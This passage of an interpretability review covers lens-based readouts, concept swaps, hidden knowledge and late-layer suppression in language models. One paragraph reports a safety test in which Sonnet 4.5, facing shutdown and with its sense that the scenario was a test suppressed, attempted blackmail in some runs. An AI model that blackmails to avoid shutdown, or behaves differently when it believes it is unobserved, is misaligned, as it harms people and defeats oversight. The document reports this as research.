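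In another test, the model had to choose A or B after reading that its last choice, A, had made it happy or sad. The lens showed "repeat" or "switch" at the full stop that ended the instructions, and replacing either strategy with the other reversed the model's choice. Nanda found this test particularly convincing because the model doesn't need a strategy at the full stop to predict the next token.

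### Which part of the vector does the work

A J-lens direction is only one way to describe "spider". The researchers therefore built a second description without the lens. For each intermediate, they averaged the model's vectors over prompts that implied it through different clues, and subtracted the average over all intermediates. They then split the result into a part that up to 25 J-lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The J-lens part held only about 10–15% of the variance. These are the results of swapping each part on 90 two-step questions:

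| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| The raw J-lens directions | 60% |
| The J-lens part of the averaged vector | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-lens part clamped | 6% |

The small part had most of the effect on the answer. The drop from 28% to 6% suggests that the remainder acted mainly by causing later layers to write the new concept along J-lens directions, since the answer rarely changed when the clamp prevented this. But the clamp also holds the original concept, "spider", in place, which could outweigh a direct effect of the remainder on the answer. The 6% therefore doesn't rule out such an effect.

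Swaps had a similar effect on what the model reported thinking about. When asked to think of a sport and then name it, the model answered "Soccer", but it answered "Rugby" after a swap replaced the first concept with the second. When all changes were rescaled to the same size, swapping the J-lens part of a concept brought the replacement into the model's top five words in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest of the concept did so in 5%. That 5% fell to zero when the J-lens part was held fixed.

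Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, point out that some of this influence may follow from the method. The J-lens selects directions by their effect on the output, so we should expect it to find influential ones. This is a fair objection to treating influence alone as a discovery, but it doesn't explain why swapping one animal for another changes the number of legs in the model's answer, since the lens selects the "ant" direction for its effect on the word "ant".

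Butlin and colleagues also separate three claims that can be confused when people use the word "workspace": that some representations are available for report and reasoning, that these representations form a single connected stream, and that the stream works like the workspace in the neuroscientific theory. They find strong evidence for the first claim and only suggestive evidence for the second. Whether a model uses "arachnid" depends only on something like the first claim, since the model could use "arachnid" through one mechanism and an arithmetic result through another.

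### Intermediate results in order

Arithmetic allows a test of timing because its steps have a fixed order. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 has to compute 21, then 42, then 49. In the J-lens, 21 reached first place at around layer 71 and 42 about eight layers later, while 49 did so only in the final layers.

The researchers then checked these depths by adding differences of averages to one layer at a time, as in the patching formula above. Replacing 21 with another number produced the matching answer only near layer 71. Replacing 42 worked near layer 79, and replacing 49 worked only in the last few layers. These results match the lens results, which is strong evidence for the depths because this method doesn't use the lens.

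The most important detail for transient structure is that replacing 21 had no effect at later layers, because the model had already used it by then. A researcher who intervened only near the output would have seen no effect and could have concluded that the model never used 21.

Swaps on Sonnet 4.5 showed that the model used each intermediate number as an input to the remaining steps. Replacing 42 with 63 made it answer 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The lens also showed the word "doubled", and swapping it for "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

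However, swapping the original 17 or 4 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to take place outside the J-lens directions. In graphs that traced influence through the model, most of the influence on the output passed through parts of the vectors that can't be identified with the lens.

### One concept, several questions

A concept that many operations can use comes closer to the "report or apply" standard of knowledge than one that serves a single calculation. The researchers tested for this by making the same swap in prompts with different questions about the same item. Replacing France with China changed the model's answer for the capital to Beijing, for the language to Chinese and for the continent to Asia.

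The swap put the right new answer first in 76 of 192 trials, which covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category. Doubling its strength raised this to 101. At normal strength, the swap succeeded in 42 of the 48 trials on countries and in none of those on number words. The results are strongest for countries, where Nanda's alternative explanation is also most plausible, though it would have to account for languages and continents as well as capitals.

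Swaps mostly failed when the original concept was already weak in the lens, as measured by the cosine between the concept's direction and the vector. This could mean that the model handles small numbers in some other way, or that it represents them along directions the J-lens misses. The arithmetic experiment shows that the model can use numbers in this format when it has computed them itself.

Swaps fail for names that span several tokens when each direction represents only one fragment of the name. No swap of "tch" for "beeth" changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But when the researchers built a direction for each whole name from passages leading up to it, swapping Tchaikovsky for Beethoven worked. A failed swap can reflect a badly chosen direction, so it should count as evidence that the model doesn't use a representation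 only if the same direction succeeds in some other task.

### Readable but not used

The researchers compared four kinds of task by giving Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages that the text never named. For a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens in every task, and across eight passages the language's name was readable at similar rates in all four. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the question's tokens.

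| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Use the language to answer something else, such as naming a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway, when it contains a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

The swapped word decided the answer in nearly every trial of the first two tasks and had almost no effect on the other two. Because the swap worked in the first two tasks, its failure in the others is evidence that the model did not use the word there. "Spanish" was just as readable in the middle layers when the model continued the passage, but the model's choice of language did not depend on it.

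The experiment shows that the word readable at the question tokens did not control the continuation. The model could still have had information about the passage's language, because the swap left the passage's tokens unchanged and the model could attend to them. A claim that the model uses a piece of information therefore has to specify both the task and the position.

A word can also appear in the J-lens because of an instruction instead of the text. When the prompt told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" rose sharply in the J-lens. But the instruction hardly changed the output of a probe for real Python code, from which the researchers had removed the J-lens directions. If the lens shows "insect" in the uncle's sentence, it might likewise reflect the uncle's premise without any change in the model's other information about the spider.

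### Used but not readable

Line length gives the opposite result. When a model writes text with fixed-width lines, it has to start each new line at roughly the right column, so it needs some record of how many characters it has written. Dehaene and Naccache note that earlier research found such a count inside language models.

In the workspace study, Sonnet 4.5 continued one passage with line breaks in about the right places while the J-lens showed no numbers at any token. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, the model answered "46", and numbers appeared in the lens at 20 positions. When they asked only for the first letter of the length, it answered "F", for "forty-six", and numbers appeared at even more positions, although the model never wrote one.

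The researchers next swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties. The reported length changed to "65" and the first letter to "S", but the line breaks didn't move. The pattern held across 11 passages.

The unchanged line breaks are weaker evidence than they seem, because if neither number is present along its J-lens direction, both amounts in $c$ are close to zero and swapping them does almost nothing. The stronger evidence is that the model breaks lines correctly, which requires information about length, while the lens shows no such information. That information became readable in words only when a question required it.

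The same is true of grammar. When a passage required a past-tense verb next, the model chose the right tense, though "past" didn't appear in the lens. The word did appear when the researchers asked the model when the events took place. A probe easily detected past-tense sentences even when "past" ranked far down the lens's list. So even if "arachnid" never appears at layer 24, the model may still be using the spider's class in a form that the lens can't turn into a word.

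### Removing many concepts at once

Swaps test one concept at a time, so the researchers also removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every token over a range of layers to find out what these directions do in general. They did not remove directions for words that were among the ten most likely next tokens in the unaltered run, so that the removal would not simply delete the model's answer.

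Accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero under the heaviest version. Performance barely changed on multiple-choice exam questions, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, classifying sentiment and judging grammar. It fell well below that of Haiku 4.5, a smaller, unmodified model, on decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions, translating and writing sonnets. Performance on school maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

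The researchers interpret this as a division between flexible reasoning and automatic processing, but the tasks may also divide by the kind of answer they require. The five tasks the model could still do let it choose among options, give a judgement or copy from a text, while most of the tasks it did worse on required it to produce new words. The J-lens includes words that the model may say later, but the exemption covered only likely next tokens. Some of the damage to trivia answers, translations and sonnets may therefore come from removing upcoming words of the answer rather than from a loss of reasoning.

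Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve these directions. The multiple-choice results fit that description, but the trivia results fit it less well, because trivia questions also test recall and performance on them fell sharply.

Removing one concept from different layers gives clearer evidence. The researchers used sentences that implied a country without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model to name either the country described or a different one. Removing "France" from layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to say "France" in both cases. Removing it from layers 38 to 54 had almost no effect when the model was asked for the country described, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country.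 Removing another country with a change of the same size had a significantly smaller effect.

The early "France" therefore had an effect, but the naming question alone would not have revealed it. The model may still have been able to name the country through self-repair, since the clues were still in the text and later layers could have identified the country again. The experiment didn't test this explanation. It does show why, when a removal has no effect on one question, researchers should try others before concluding that the model doesn't use the concept.

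Removal is harder to interpret when the model writes a long answer. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and discovered that the executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional" as the model read the emails. With these and related words removed, the model said it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0.

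Nanda's "boring hypothesis" is that the removal just stops the model from writing such words. Once a model has written that a scenario is a test, that sentence affects everything it writes afterwards. The removal could then have changed the model's behaviour through its written reasoning, even if the silent "fake" had no other role, though Nanda still expects some real effect. Single-word answers such as "6" avoid this problem because the model writes nothing before them that could influence the answer.

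### Use by later tokens

To test whether later tokens use middle-layer content from earlier ones, the researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in it and asked what it noticed. They added the direction for a word such as "lightning" while the model read the question. The model later reported the added concept in most trials, but it did not write the word earlier in its reply.

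Attention has to carry such content from one position to another. The researchers used the weights to identify the 1% of attention heads in the workspace layers that copied J-lens directions most strongly and faithfully. Switching these heads off cut the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers did not reduce it. The effect on ordinary prediction was much smaller. The most likely next token changed at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

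Butlin and colleagues consider these heads inconclusive evidence for a single shared channel, because the heads' scores are averages. Each head might relay only some of the concepts, or relay them imperfectly. The drop from 54% to 9% is good evidence for the narrower claim that later tokens use earlier middle-layer content.

Dehaene and Naccache suggested another test, adapted from a method psychologists use to study whether an association can bridge a delay. The first word of a sequence determines the last, so a sequence that starts with "violin", for example, always ends with "river". The number of distracting words between them varies. In preliminary results, removing J-lens directions impaired the model when there were words in between but not when the two words were adjacent.

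### Results on an open model

All the main experiments used Claude models, whose weights are not public. Other researchers had already used the logit lens to find the intermediate step of two-step questions and redirect the answer, so the basic effect doesn't depend on the J-lens. The replication on Qwen 3.6 27B tested more of the study's claims, with a J-lens fitted on 25 short texts.

| Test on Qwen | Result |
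|---|---|
| Swapping the item that the model reports thinking of | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| English intermediates in multilingual prompts | Replicated, for both reading and swapping |
| Two-step facts | Some effect, but swapping the answer worked better |
| Planned rhymes and arithmetic | Failed to replicate |
| Division of the layers into three blocks | Less clean, with two or three overlapping bands in the middle |

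Nanda considers the core claims replicated and attributes the failures to possible experimenter error or a weaker model. That may be right, but the rhyme and arithmetic results that failed to replicate were among the most convincing on Claude. Until someone reproduces them on other models, it is safer to treat them as findings about Claude models than about language models in general. The same caution applies to the 38% and 92% boundaries, which a researcher working on another model should measure again.

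The Qwen team also found that on ambiguous text, such as the pun "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the J-lens showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean". When the team pushed the vectors away from these tokens, the model more often missed the joke and praised eggs as a healthy breakfast. Removing the tokens' directions had little effect, as did pushing at only one position. The tokens may be part of how Qwen interprets ambiguous text, and self-repair or an inaccurate direction may have hidden the effect of removal. The stronger push may also have damaged the model's grasp of the text more generally, although the team kept only coherent, relevant replies and compared the result with other steering directions.

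## Right answers in the middle layers and wrong answers at the output

Interventions can show that the spider model uses "arachnid", but they don't explain why it then outputs "insect". Researchers have found the same pattern in several tasks and often concluded that the model knew the answer and its last layers suppressed it. A lens or a probe alone can't establish this, because the right answer may rank first in the middle layers by chance, or a probe may compute an answer that the model never computed.

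### Copying wrong labels from the prompt

The published experiment most similar to the uncle's sentence uses misleading examples. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) gave 11 models up to 40 labelled texts followed by a new text to label. The labels were right in one version and consistently wrong in another, with every positive review labelled "negative" and every negative one "positive". The wrong labels lowered the accuracy of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, by an average of 28 percentage points over 14 datasets. On tasks with three or more labels, GPT-J increasingly chose the particular wrong label that the examples pointed to, so it was copying the pattern and not just making random errors.

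The researchers then read each layer with the logit lens. In the early layers, accuracy was similar with right and wrong examples. In GPT-J the two curves separated between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets, and after this "critical layer" accuracy rose with right examples and fell with wrong ones. Halawi and colleagues call the fall overthinking, because the model would have done better by stopping early. They also removed parts of the layers after a cutoff (layer 16 in GPT-J). These are the accuracies with wrong examples, each with a standard error of about 1.5 points:

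| Model | Whole model | Without late attention | Without late feed-forward networks | Without late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 46.1% | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.6% | 38.0% | 47.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 44.4% | 44.8% | 46.1% |

The effect is large only in GPT-J. Even there, removing the late layers reduced the difference between right and wrong examples from 28 points to 16, so more than half of that difference was already present at layer 16.

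The best causal evidence comes from removing five attention heads. The researchers chose them using a toy task with examples such as "beet: sport", looking for heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new text. Removing these heads closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap across the 14 real datasets, while removing five random heads barely helped. The chosen heads raised the wrong label's score by 6.5 more than the right label's, compared with an average of −0.04 for random sets of heads. They work mainly by favouring the wrong label over the right one, which they can do without lowering the right label's score.

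A fixed preference for one label can't explain the middle layers' accuracy. On two-label tasks, the researchers counted a prediction as correct only if the right label's probability was above that label's median for the dataset, so always preferring "positive" would not raise the score. A lucky choice of layer is also an unlikely explanation, since stopping GPT-J at layer 16 beat running the whole model on all but one dataset. When the researchers replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B" in one task, stopping early no longer did better than chance, which suggests that the middle layers had relied on what the original labels mean.

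The final answer may not have been a mistake. Someone asked to continue a list in which every good review is labeled "negative" might well write "negative" too, and language models learn to continue text. The experiment supports the view that a model can represent the right answer while the prompt leads it to output a different one. The prompt could likewise lead a model to "insect" in the uncle's sentence without any fault in the last layers.

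### Guesses and candidates

Some early answers are only guesses. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) follows predictions through four models with the tuned lens. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, although these tokens made up only about a third of the final predictions. About 80% of these early guesses had changed by the last layer. The researchers suspected that the lens itself favoured common tokens, so they trained versions of it that learned from the most frequent token a thousandth as often. That token still dominated the early layers.

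"Arachnid" is too rare to be a guess of this kind, but it could be one of several candidates. On multiple-choice questions, the models brought all the valid options into the top ranks within about the first half of their layers and chose between them later. A patching experiment that didn't use the lens supports this division. Gupta and colleagues copied the vector from a question about the sentiment of a review into a run on a question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they copied the vector in early layers, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it after the transition.

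A model may also favor a default answer before it settles on a final one. Pythia-6.9B leaned towards "A" in its middle layers, and on sentiment questions it ranked "positive" first on average until the last layer. A default can look like suppressed knowledge if we count only the questions where the right answer leads in the middle layers and loses at the output. Suppose a model always ranks "A" first in its middle layers and finally answers 60% of four-option questions correctly, whichever letter is right. If "A" is the right answer to 25% of the questions, the model gets 40% of those wrong. The right answer would then lead in the middle and lose at the output on 10% of all questions, even though the middle layers contained no information about which answer was right. The model would also switch from a wrong answer to the right one on 60% of the remaining 75%, which is 45% of all questions.

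A model can also be correct to suppress a right answer in the late layers, when repeating that answer would be wrong. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, a 2025 study of questions with several right answers, found that models promote all the answers and then suppress the ones they have already given.

When a model gets a fact wrong, the right answer may have been its second choice throughout. In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) asked four models 2,256 questions, such as which country a person is a citizen of, with 62 possible answers. At each layer, Rana averaged the vectors of all the questions that received the same answer. A question's vector became closest to the average for its own answer quite suddenly, at a layer between 47% and 71% of the way through the model. Near the output, moving the vector of a wrongly answered question from the average for the given answer to the average for the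 right one corrected 83–97% of answers, while random moves of the same size corrected 2–4%.

Rana then looked at near misses, where the model answered the open question wrong but picked the right option in multiple choice. At the layer of the jump, the right answer's average was typically the closest or second closest to the vector, compared with fourth to eighth closest for other errors. This ranking separated near misses from other errors with an AUC of 0.75–0.82. The right answer's rank in the final scores did about as well, with an AUC of 0.77–0.82. The right answer was therefore still visible at the output, and the results don't require late layers to have hidden it.

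### Recognising an answer that the model never gives

The most careful attempt to measure hidden knowledge starts from rankings, which avoids judging a model by one answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compare every right answer to a question $q$ with every plausible wrong one. If $A$ is the set of right answers, $W$ the set of wrong ones, and $S$ some way of scoring answers with the model, then the model's knowledge is

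$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a \in A}\,\sum_{w \in W} \mathbf{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,w)\big]$$

The full definition averages this over different wordings of the question, but the experiments used only one wording per question. The model knows a fact perfectly if $K$ is 1. It has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if a score that uses its internal states gives a significantly higher average $K$ than any score based on its output probabilities.

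Gemma-2-9B's answers to "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" are an example of this. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

| Answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" when asked to check it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
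| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

By this definition, the probe shows perfect knowledge, even though it gave every answer a less than even chance of being right.

Gekhman and colleagues tested three models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from each model, had another model grade them, and added the reference answer if it was missing. The probe scored higher than all three output-based scores in every combination of model and topic. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of questions, the model never produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one.

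These results are less relevant to transient structure than they appear, because the probe read the model's vectors after the model had processed the question together with a proposed answer. They show that the model can recognise "Volvo Buses" as right, much as people can recognise names they can't recall, but not that "Volvo Buses" was present in the middle layers while the model was writing "BMW".

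The size of the measured gap depends on which output-based scores the researchers tried. The definition covers all possible scores, but the study tested only three. Asking the model to check an answer did better than the other two in every case, and a better checking question might narrow the gap further. The researchers chose the layer using a separate set of questions, so there is no concern that they picked it after seeing the results.

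The probe may have learned the task itself, which is harder to rule out. Its right examples were the model's first-choice answers that exactly matched the reference name, while its wrong examples came from much more random sampling. The probe could therefore have partly learned to tell standard names from odd ones. Training a classifier on only the text of the question and answer would show how much this matters.

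Such baselines can match or beat a probe. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe had to pick a correct answer from four that a model had written. It succeeded on 34 of 39 questions, where random choice would average 23. A selector that used only features such as the answer's length and whether it contained a final line succeeded on 35. On a second set of 32 questions, the probe succeeded on 27 and the simple selector on 24, too small a difference to show which is better. Villuri and colleagues found something similar when models wrote out logical conclusions. In a 4-billion-parameter model, ten features of the visible text predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe on the model's internal states.

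The practical gain from the hidden knowledge was also small. Gekhman and colleagues' models answered 21.2% of questions correctly by default. Choosing the most probable of 1,000 sampled answers gave 22.3%, and choosing the one with the best probe score gave 23.7%. Choosing by probe score gave 32.0% when the reference answers were added to the samples.

### A badly placed threshold

Qwen3-0.6B, the small model that answered "YES" to all 1,200 questions about logical validity, looks like an extreme case of hidden knowledge. But its final scores also ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones most of the time. When the model must choose between the two words, its answer depends on a single number, the margin

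$$m = (u_{\text{YES}} - u_{\text{NO}}) \cdot h^{(L)}$$

where $u_{\text{YES}}$ and $u_{\text{NO}}$ are the unembedding's directions for the two words and $h^{(L)}$ is the rescaled final vector. The model answers "YES" if $m$ is above zero. Here the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

Villuri and colleagues subtracted one constant from all the margins, testing it on each of the 30 proof structures after fitting it on the other 29. This raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Subtracting the median, which requires knowing only that half of the conclusions are valid, worked just as well. Adding four worked examples to the prompt was equally effective. It moved the average margin very close to zero and mostly preserved the order of the questions. Across 90 combinations of model, wording and answer words, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation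 of −0.93.

Larger models needed less correction:

| Qwen3 model | Free answers | Forced to choose | One constant subtracted | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 50.0% | 50.0% | 81.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| 4 billion | 93.2% | 92.3% | 92.7% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 8 billion | 84.8% | 94.3% | 94.2% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

(The largest model did worse in free answers mainly because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither "YES" nor "NO".) The output scores hid only the difference between the last two columns, which is small but not zero. A probe trained on other proofs gave the right verdict on 63.4% of the 82 questions that the middle model got wrong.

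The probe's result holds up against most of the other objections. The researchers chose its layer using only the training structures, and they got layer 18 every time. When they removed the premises, the AUC dropped only from 0.962 to 0.817, so a good part of the signal came from how plausible each conclusion sounded. But when a false conclusion was the true one with the roles of two things swapped, removing the premises cut the AUC from 0.915 to 0.592. At least for those questions, the model must have compared the conclusion with the premises.

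To rule out plausibility as a cue, they described an ant's moves on a grid and proposed a final position, using right answers to other questions as the wrong positions. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, both close to chance. On paths of two or three moves, the AUCs were 0.587 and 0.704. The shorter paths give clearer evidence of hidden knowledge than the logic task does, because the probe separates right answers from wrong ones much better than the output scores do.

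A threshold can't explain every failure. When the 4-billion-parameter model had to answer "A" or "B" instead of using meaningful words, the margin had an AUC of 0.03 for one order of the options. The scores separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly, but in the wrong direction. The model had evidently computed validity and then mapped the result to the wrong letter.

A misplaced threshold doesn't affect Gekhman and colleagues' measure, because adding the same number to every answer's score leaves the answers in the same order. It can affect the results of many other probing studies. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) trained one probe to detect whether a maths problem was unsolvable and another to detect whether the model would call it unsolvable. Across seven models, the first had an AUC of 0.655–0.872 and the second 0.831–0.937.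 Warning the models that a problem might be unsolvable mostly changed the second probe's classification. In Gemma4-31B, the stronger of two warnings changed only the second probe's classification in 55.2% of cases and only the first probe's in 8.4%.

Xiros and colleagues conclude that prompts change what a model communicates more than what it knows. But they trained the probes on all the prompts together. A problem's solvability is the same under every prompt, so training pushed the first probe to ignore the prompt, while the second had to track how the prompt changed the model's reply. Some of the stability of "knowledge" across prompts may therefore come from the training labels.

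### Counting letters

Language models were long known for miscounting letters. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) gave Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is". The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would be correct 33% of the time, and the models' accuracy was close to that. The Qwen and Gemma base models nearly always answered "1", while Llama's answers were spread almost evenly over the three counts.

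Linear probes did much better. At the last token of the word, they predicted the count with more than 80% accuracy in most layers of every model. According to the abstract, models often compute the right answer and late layers then suppress it.

The researchers trained and tested the probes on different words, so the probes can't have memorised each word's count. Datta and colleagues argue that this makes control tasks unnecessary. But using different words doesn't show that the models counted. If the vector records how a word is spelled, a linear probe can do the counting itself by adding up evidence for each letter. The researchers also trained a separate probe for every letter, so the letter to count was built into each probe, whereas the model has to get it from the prompt. A single probe for all letters would be a fairer test.

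Some of the information also became harder to read before the late layers could have suppressed it. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes on individual tokens were more than 90% accurate in the first layers, but at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, accuracy stayed below 80% in every layer.

The evidence for suppression comes mostly from the logit lens and a measure that the study calls the probability gap:

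$$\Delta_p = P(\text{answer given}) - P(\text{right answer})$$

Datta and colleagues tracked it through the layers on about 100 wrong answers. In Qwen2.5-3B, it grew by about 4 percentage points at the second-to-last feed-forward network, 9 at the final attention step and 8 at the final feed-forward network. In Llama-3.2-3B, the final feed-forward network accounted for nearly all of the late growth, about 7.5 points.

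The gap has to be positive at the output, because the researchers selected cases in which the model preferred a wrong answer. It can also grow without anything acting against the right one. Writing $s$ for the combined probability of the two answers and $d$ for the difference between their scores before the softmax gives

$$\Delta_p = s\,\tanh(d/2)$$

so the gap widens whenever the two answers gain probability from other words, even if $d$ stays the same. Suppose the right count is 2 and the model will answer "1". The next table starts from a middle layer that spreads most of its probability over words other than numbers. Each of the last three rows starts from the second.

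| What the late layers do | "1" | "2" (right) | "3" | Gap | Odds of "2" over "3" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% | 4% | 1% | 1 point | 4 to 1 |
| Move all probability to the three counts | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10 points | 4 to 1 |
| Then double all score differences | 59.5% | 38.1% | 2.4% | 21.4 points | 16 to 1 |
| Or raise the score of "1" by 1 | 73.1% | 21.5% | 5.4% | 51.6 points | 4 to 1 |
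| Or lower the score of "2" by 1 | 66.9% | 19.7% | 13.4% | 47.2 points | 1.5 to 1 |

Only the last row shows suppression of the right answer, and its gap is not the largest. In the second row, the probability of the right answer and the gap both grow tenfold. The last column helps distinguish these cases because "3" is neither the right answer nor the one the model gave. If late layers act against the right count, "2" should become less likely relative to both "3" and "1". For a model that answers "1" to everything, it would also help to look at words where "1" is right. If the final layer makes "1" more likely there too, it is adding a default answer. Consistent with this, Datta and colleagues say that the final layer amplifies the models' simple answer strategies.

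Of the study's other tests, activation patching comes closest to showing suppression. The researchers changed the word or letter in a prompt, patched in one component's output from the original prompt, and measured how far this restored the original answer:

$$\text{restored} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{changed}}}{\Delta_{\text{original}} - \Delta_{\text{changed}}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the score of the original prompt's right count minus the average score of the main alternatives. A component that adds the same push towards "1" in both runs restores nothing, so this test can separate a default from a response to the word. One late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B had a negative value of around 10–15%, meaning that its output on the original prompt worked against the right count.

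This evidence about one head is real but limited. The researchers kept only pairs in which the model already favoured the right count on the original prompt, so the test doesn't cover the wrong answers in the lens analysis. Their averages also give large effects more weight. A head with −30% in one case and zero in nine others would average −30% by their formula and −3% by an ordinary mean.

The researchers also patched feed-forward network outputs from one prompt into another, but they don't report removing the final network, which they hold mainly responsible, or replacing its output with an average. Removing it would delete both its default push and its response to the particular word, while replacing its output with the average over many prompts would delete only the response. If replacement corrected wrong answers, the network would be suppressing counts the model had computed. If only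 removal helped, the more likely cause would be the default push, and a constant correction like the one for the "YES" model might recover some of the counts.

### Testing for late suppression

Late layers contain many neurons that lower the scores of particular words. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) found the highest density of such neurons in the final layers of every model it examined. It suggests they may delete features that are no longer needed, rule out invalid words or adjust the model's confidence.

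A model can reduce its average training loss by lowering the probability of its top answer, even though this sometimes lowers the right answer. Suppose a model has two candidates and the one it ranks first is right 70% of the time. Giving that candidate a probability of 95% results in an average loss of 0.93 nats, and lowering it to 70% reduces the loss to 0.61. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) interprets the final layer of GPT-2 in this way. When the model had to name a country's capital, late attention heads and the last feed-forward network reduced the probability of the right city. Subtracting a constant part of the final layer's contribution weakened this effect, so part of the effect didn't depend on the question.

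Researchers can test for suppression directly by changing the suspected component and checking the output. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) used sentences in which one name appears twice and the other name is the right continuation. It replaced each attention head's output in turn with that head's average output and selected the head whose replacement most weakened the preference for the right name. In the unaltered model, that head attended to the repeated name and directly lowered its score. Together, the intervention, the attention pattern and the direct effect make a convincing case that the head suppresses the repeated name, which here helps the model answer correctly.

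Such tests are useful partly because a proposed explanation can fail them. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) had conjectured that feed-forward networks in layers 28 to 35 caused a late suppression effect. The paper withdrew the conjecture after patching those networks one at a time and finding that none had an effect of the expected size.

For the spider model, these checks would help distinguish suppressed knowledge from a passing candidate. The researcher should first choose the layer using other sentences, because the best of 40 layers will look good partly by chance.

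| Check | Result that counts against suppression | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the spider with a beetle and have the uncle call beetles arachnids | "Arachnid" still leads at layer 24 | "Insect" now leads there |
| Over many animals, count changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right | A fixed default would produce as many changes from right to wrong | Changes from right to wrong are clearly more common than that |
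| Train a classifier on the text alone | It predicts the animal's class as well as the probe does | The probe does much better on new animals |
| Subtract each class word's average final score | The right class now wins, so the threshold was at fault | The right class still loses |
| Follow "arachnid" against a third class, such as "reptile" | Only "insect" gains on "arachnid" | "Arachnid" loses ground to both |
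| Replace the suspected late component with its average output | The answers stay wrong, or replacing random components helps as much | Wrong answers become right, and right ones stay right |

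## Choosing which layers to report

The choice of layer depends on what the result is for. To predict the spider model's next word, a researcher should read layer 40, where "insect" leads, but to find out whether the model has classified the spider, they should look nearer layer 24. Choosing the layer carelessly can produce an impressive result even when there is no real effect.

### Five purposes

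| Purpose | Where to look first | Test that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Predict what the model will say | The final scores for the next token; for longer answers, whichever layer does best on separate data | Accuracy on new prompts, compared with what the final scores already predict |
| Find what the model could report | A band of middle layers, measured on the model in question | Swap the concept, then ask several different questions |
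| Extract features for another task | All layers, with the last one as a baseline | Accuracy on new data from that task |
| Change a fact | Early and middle feed-forward networks, at the last token of the subject | Try the edit at several layers; check paraphrases and neighbouring facts |
| Check that a fact is gone | Every layer, at every position from the subject onwards | Probes trained on other facts, plus several ways of asking |

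For the next token, the final scores are the model's prediction, so a probe on an earlier layer has nothing to add. Longer answers are different because later tokens can also draw on the prompt's middle layers. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) used a linear probe on the last token of the prompt to predict whether Qwen3-4B would write working code. The probe reached an AUC of 0.881 on 444 programming tasks, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. It still reached 0.842 after Di Cicco removed from the vectors everything that prompt length could linearly predict.

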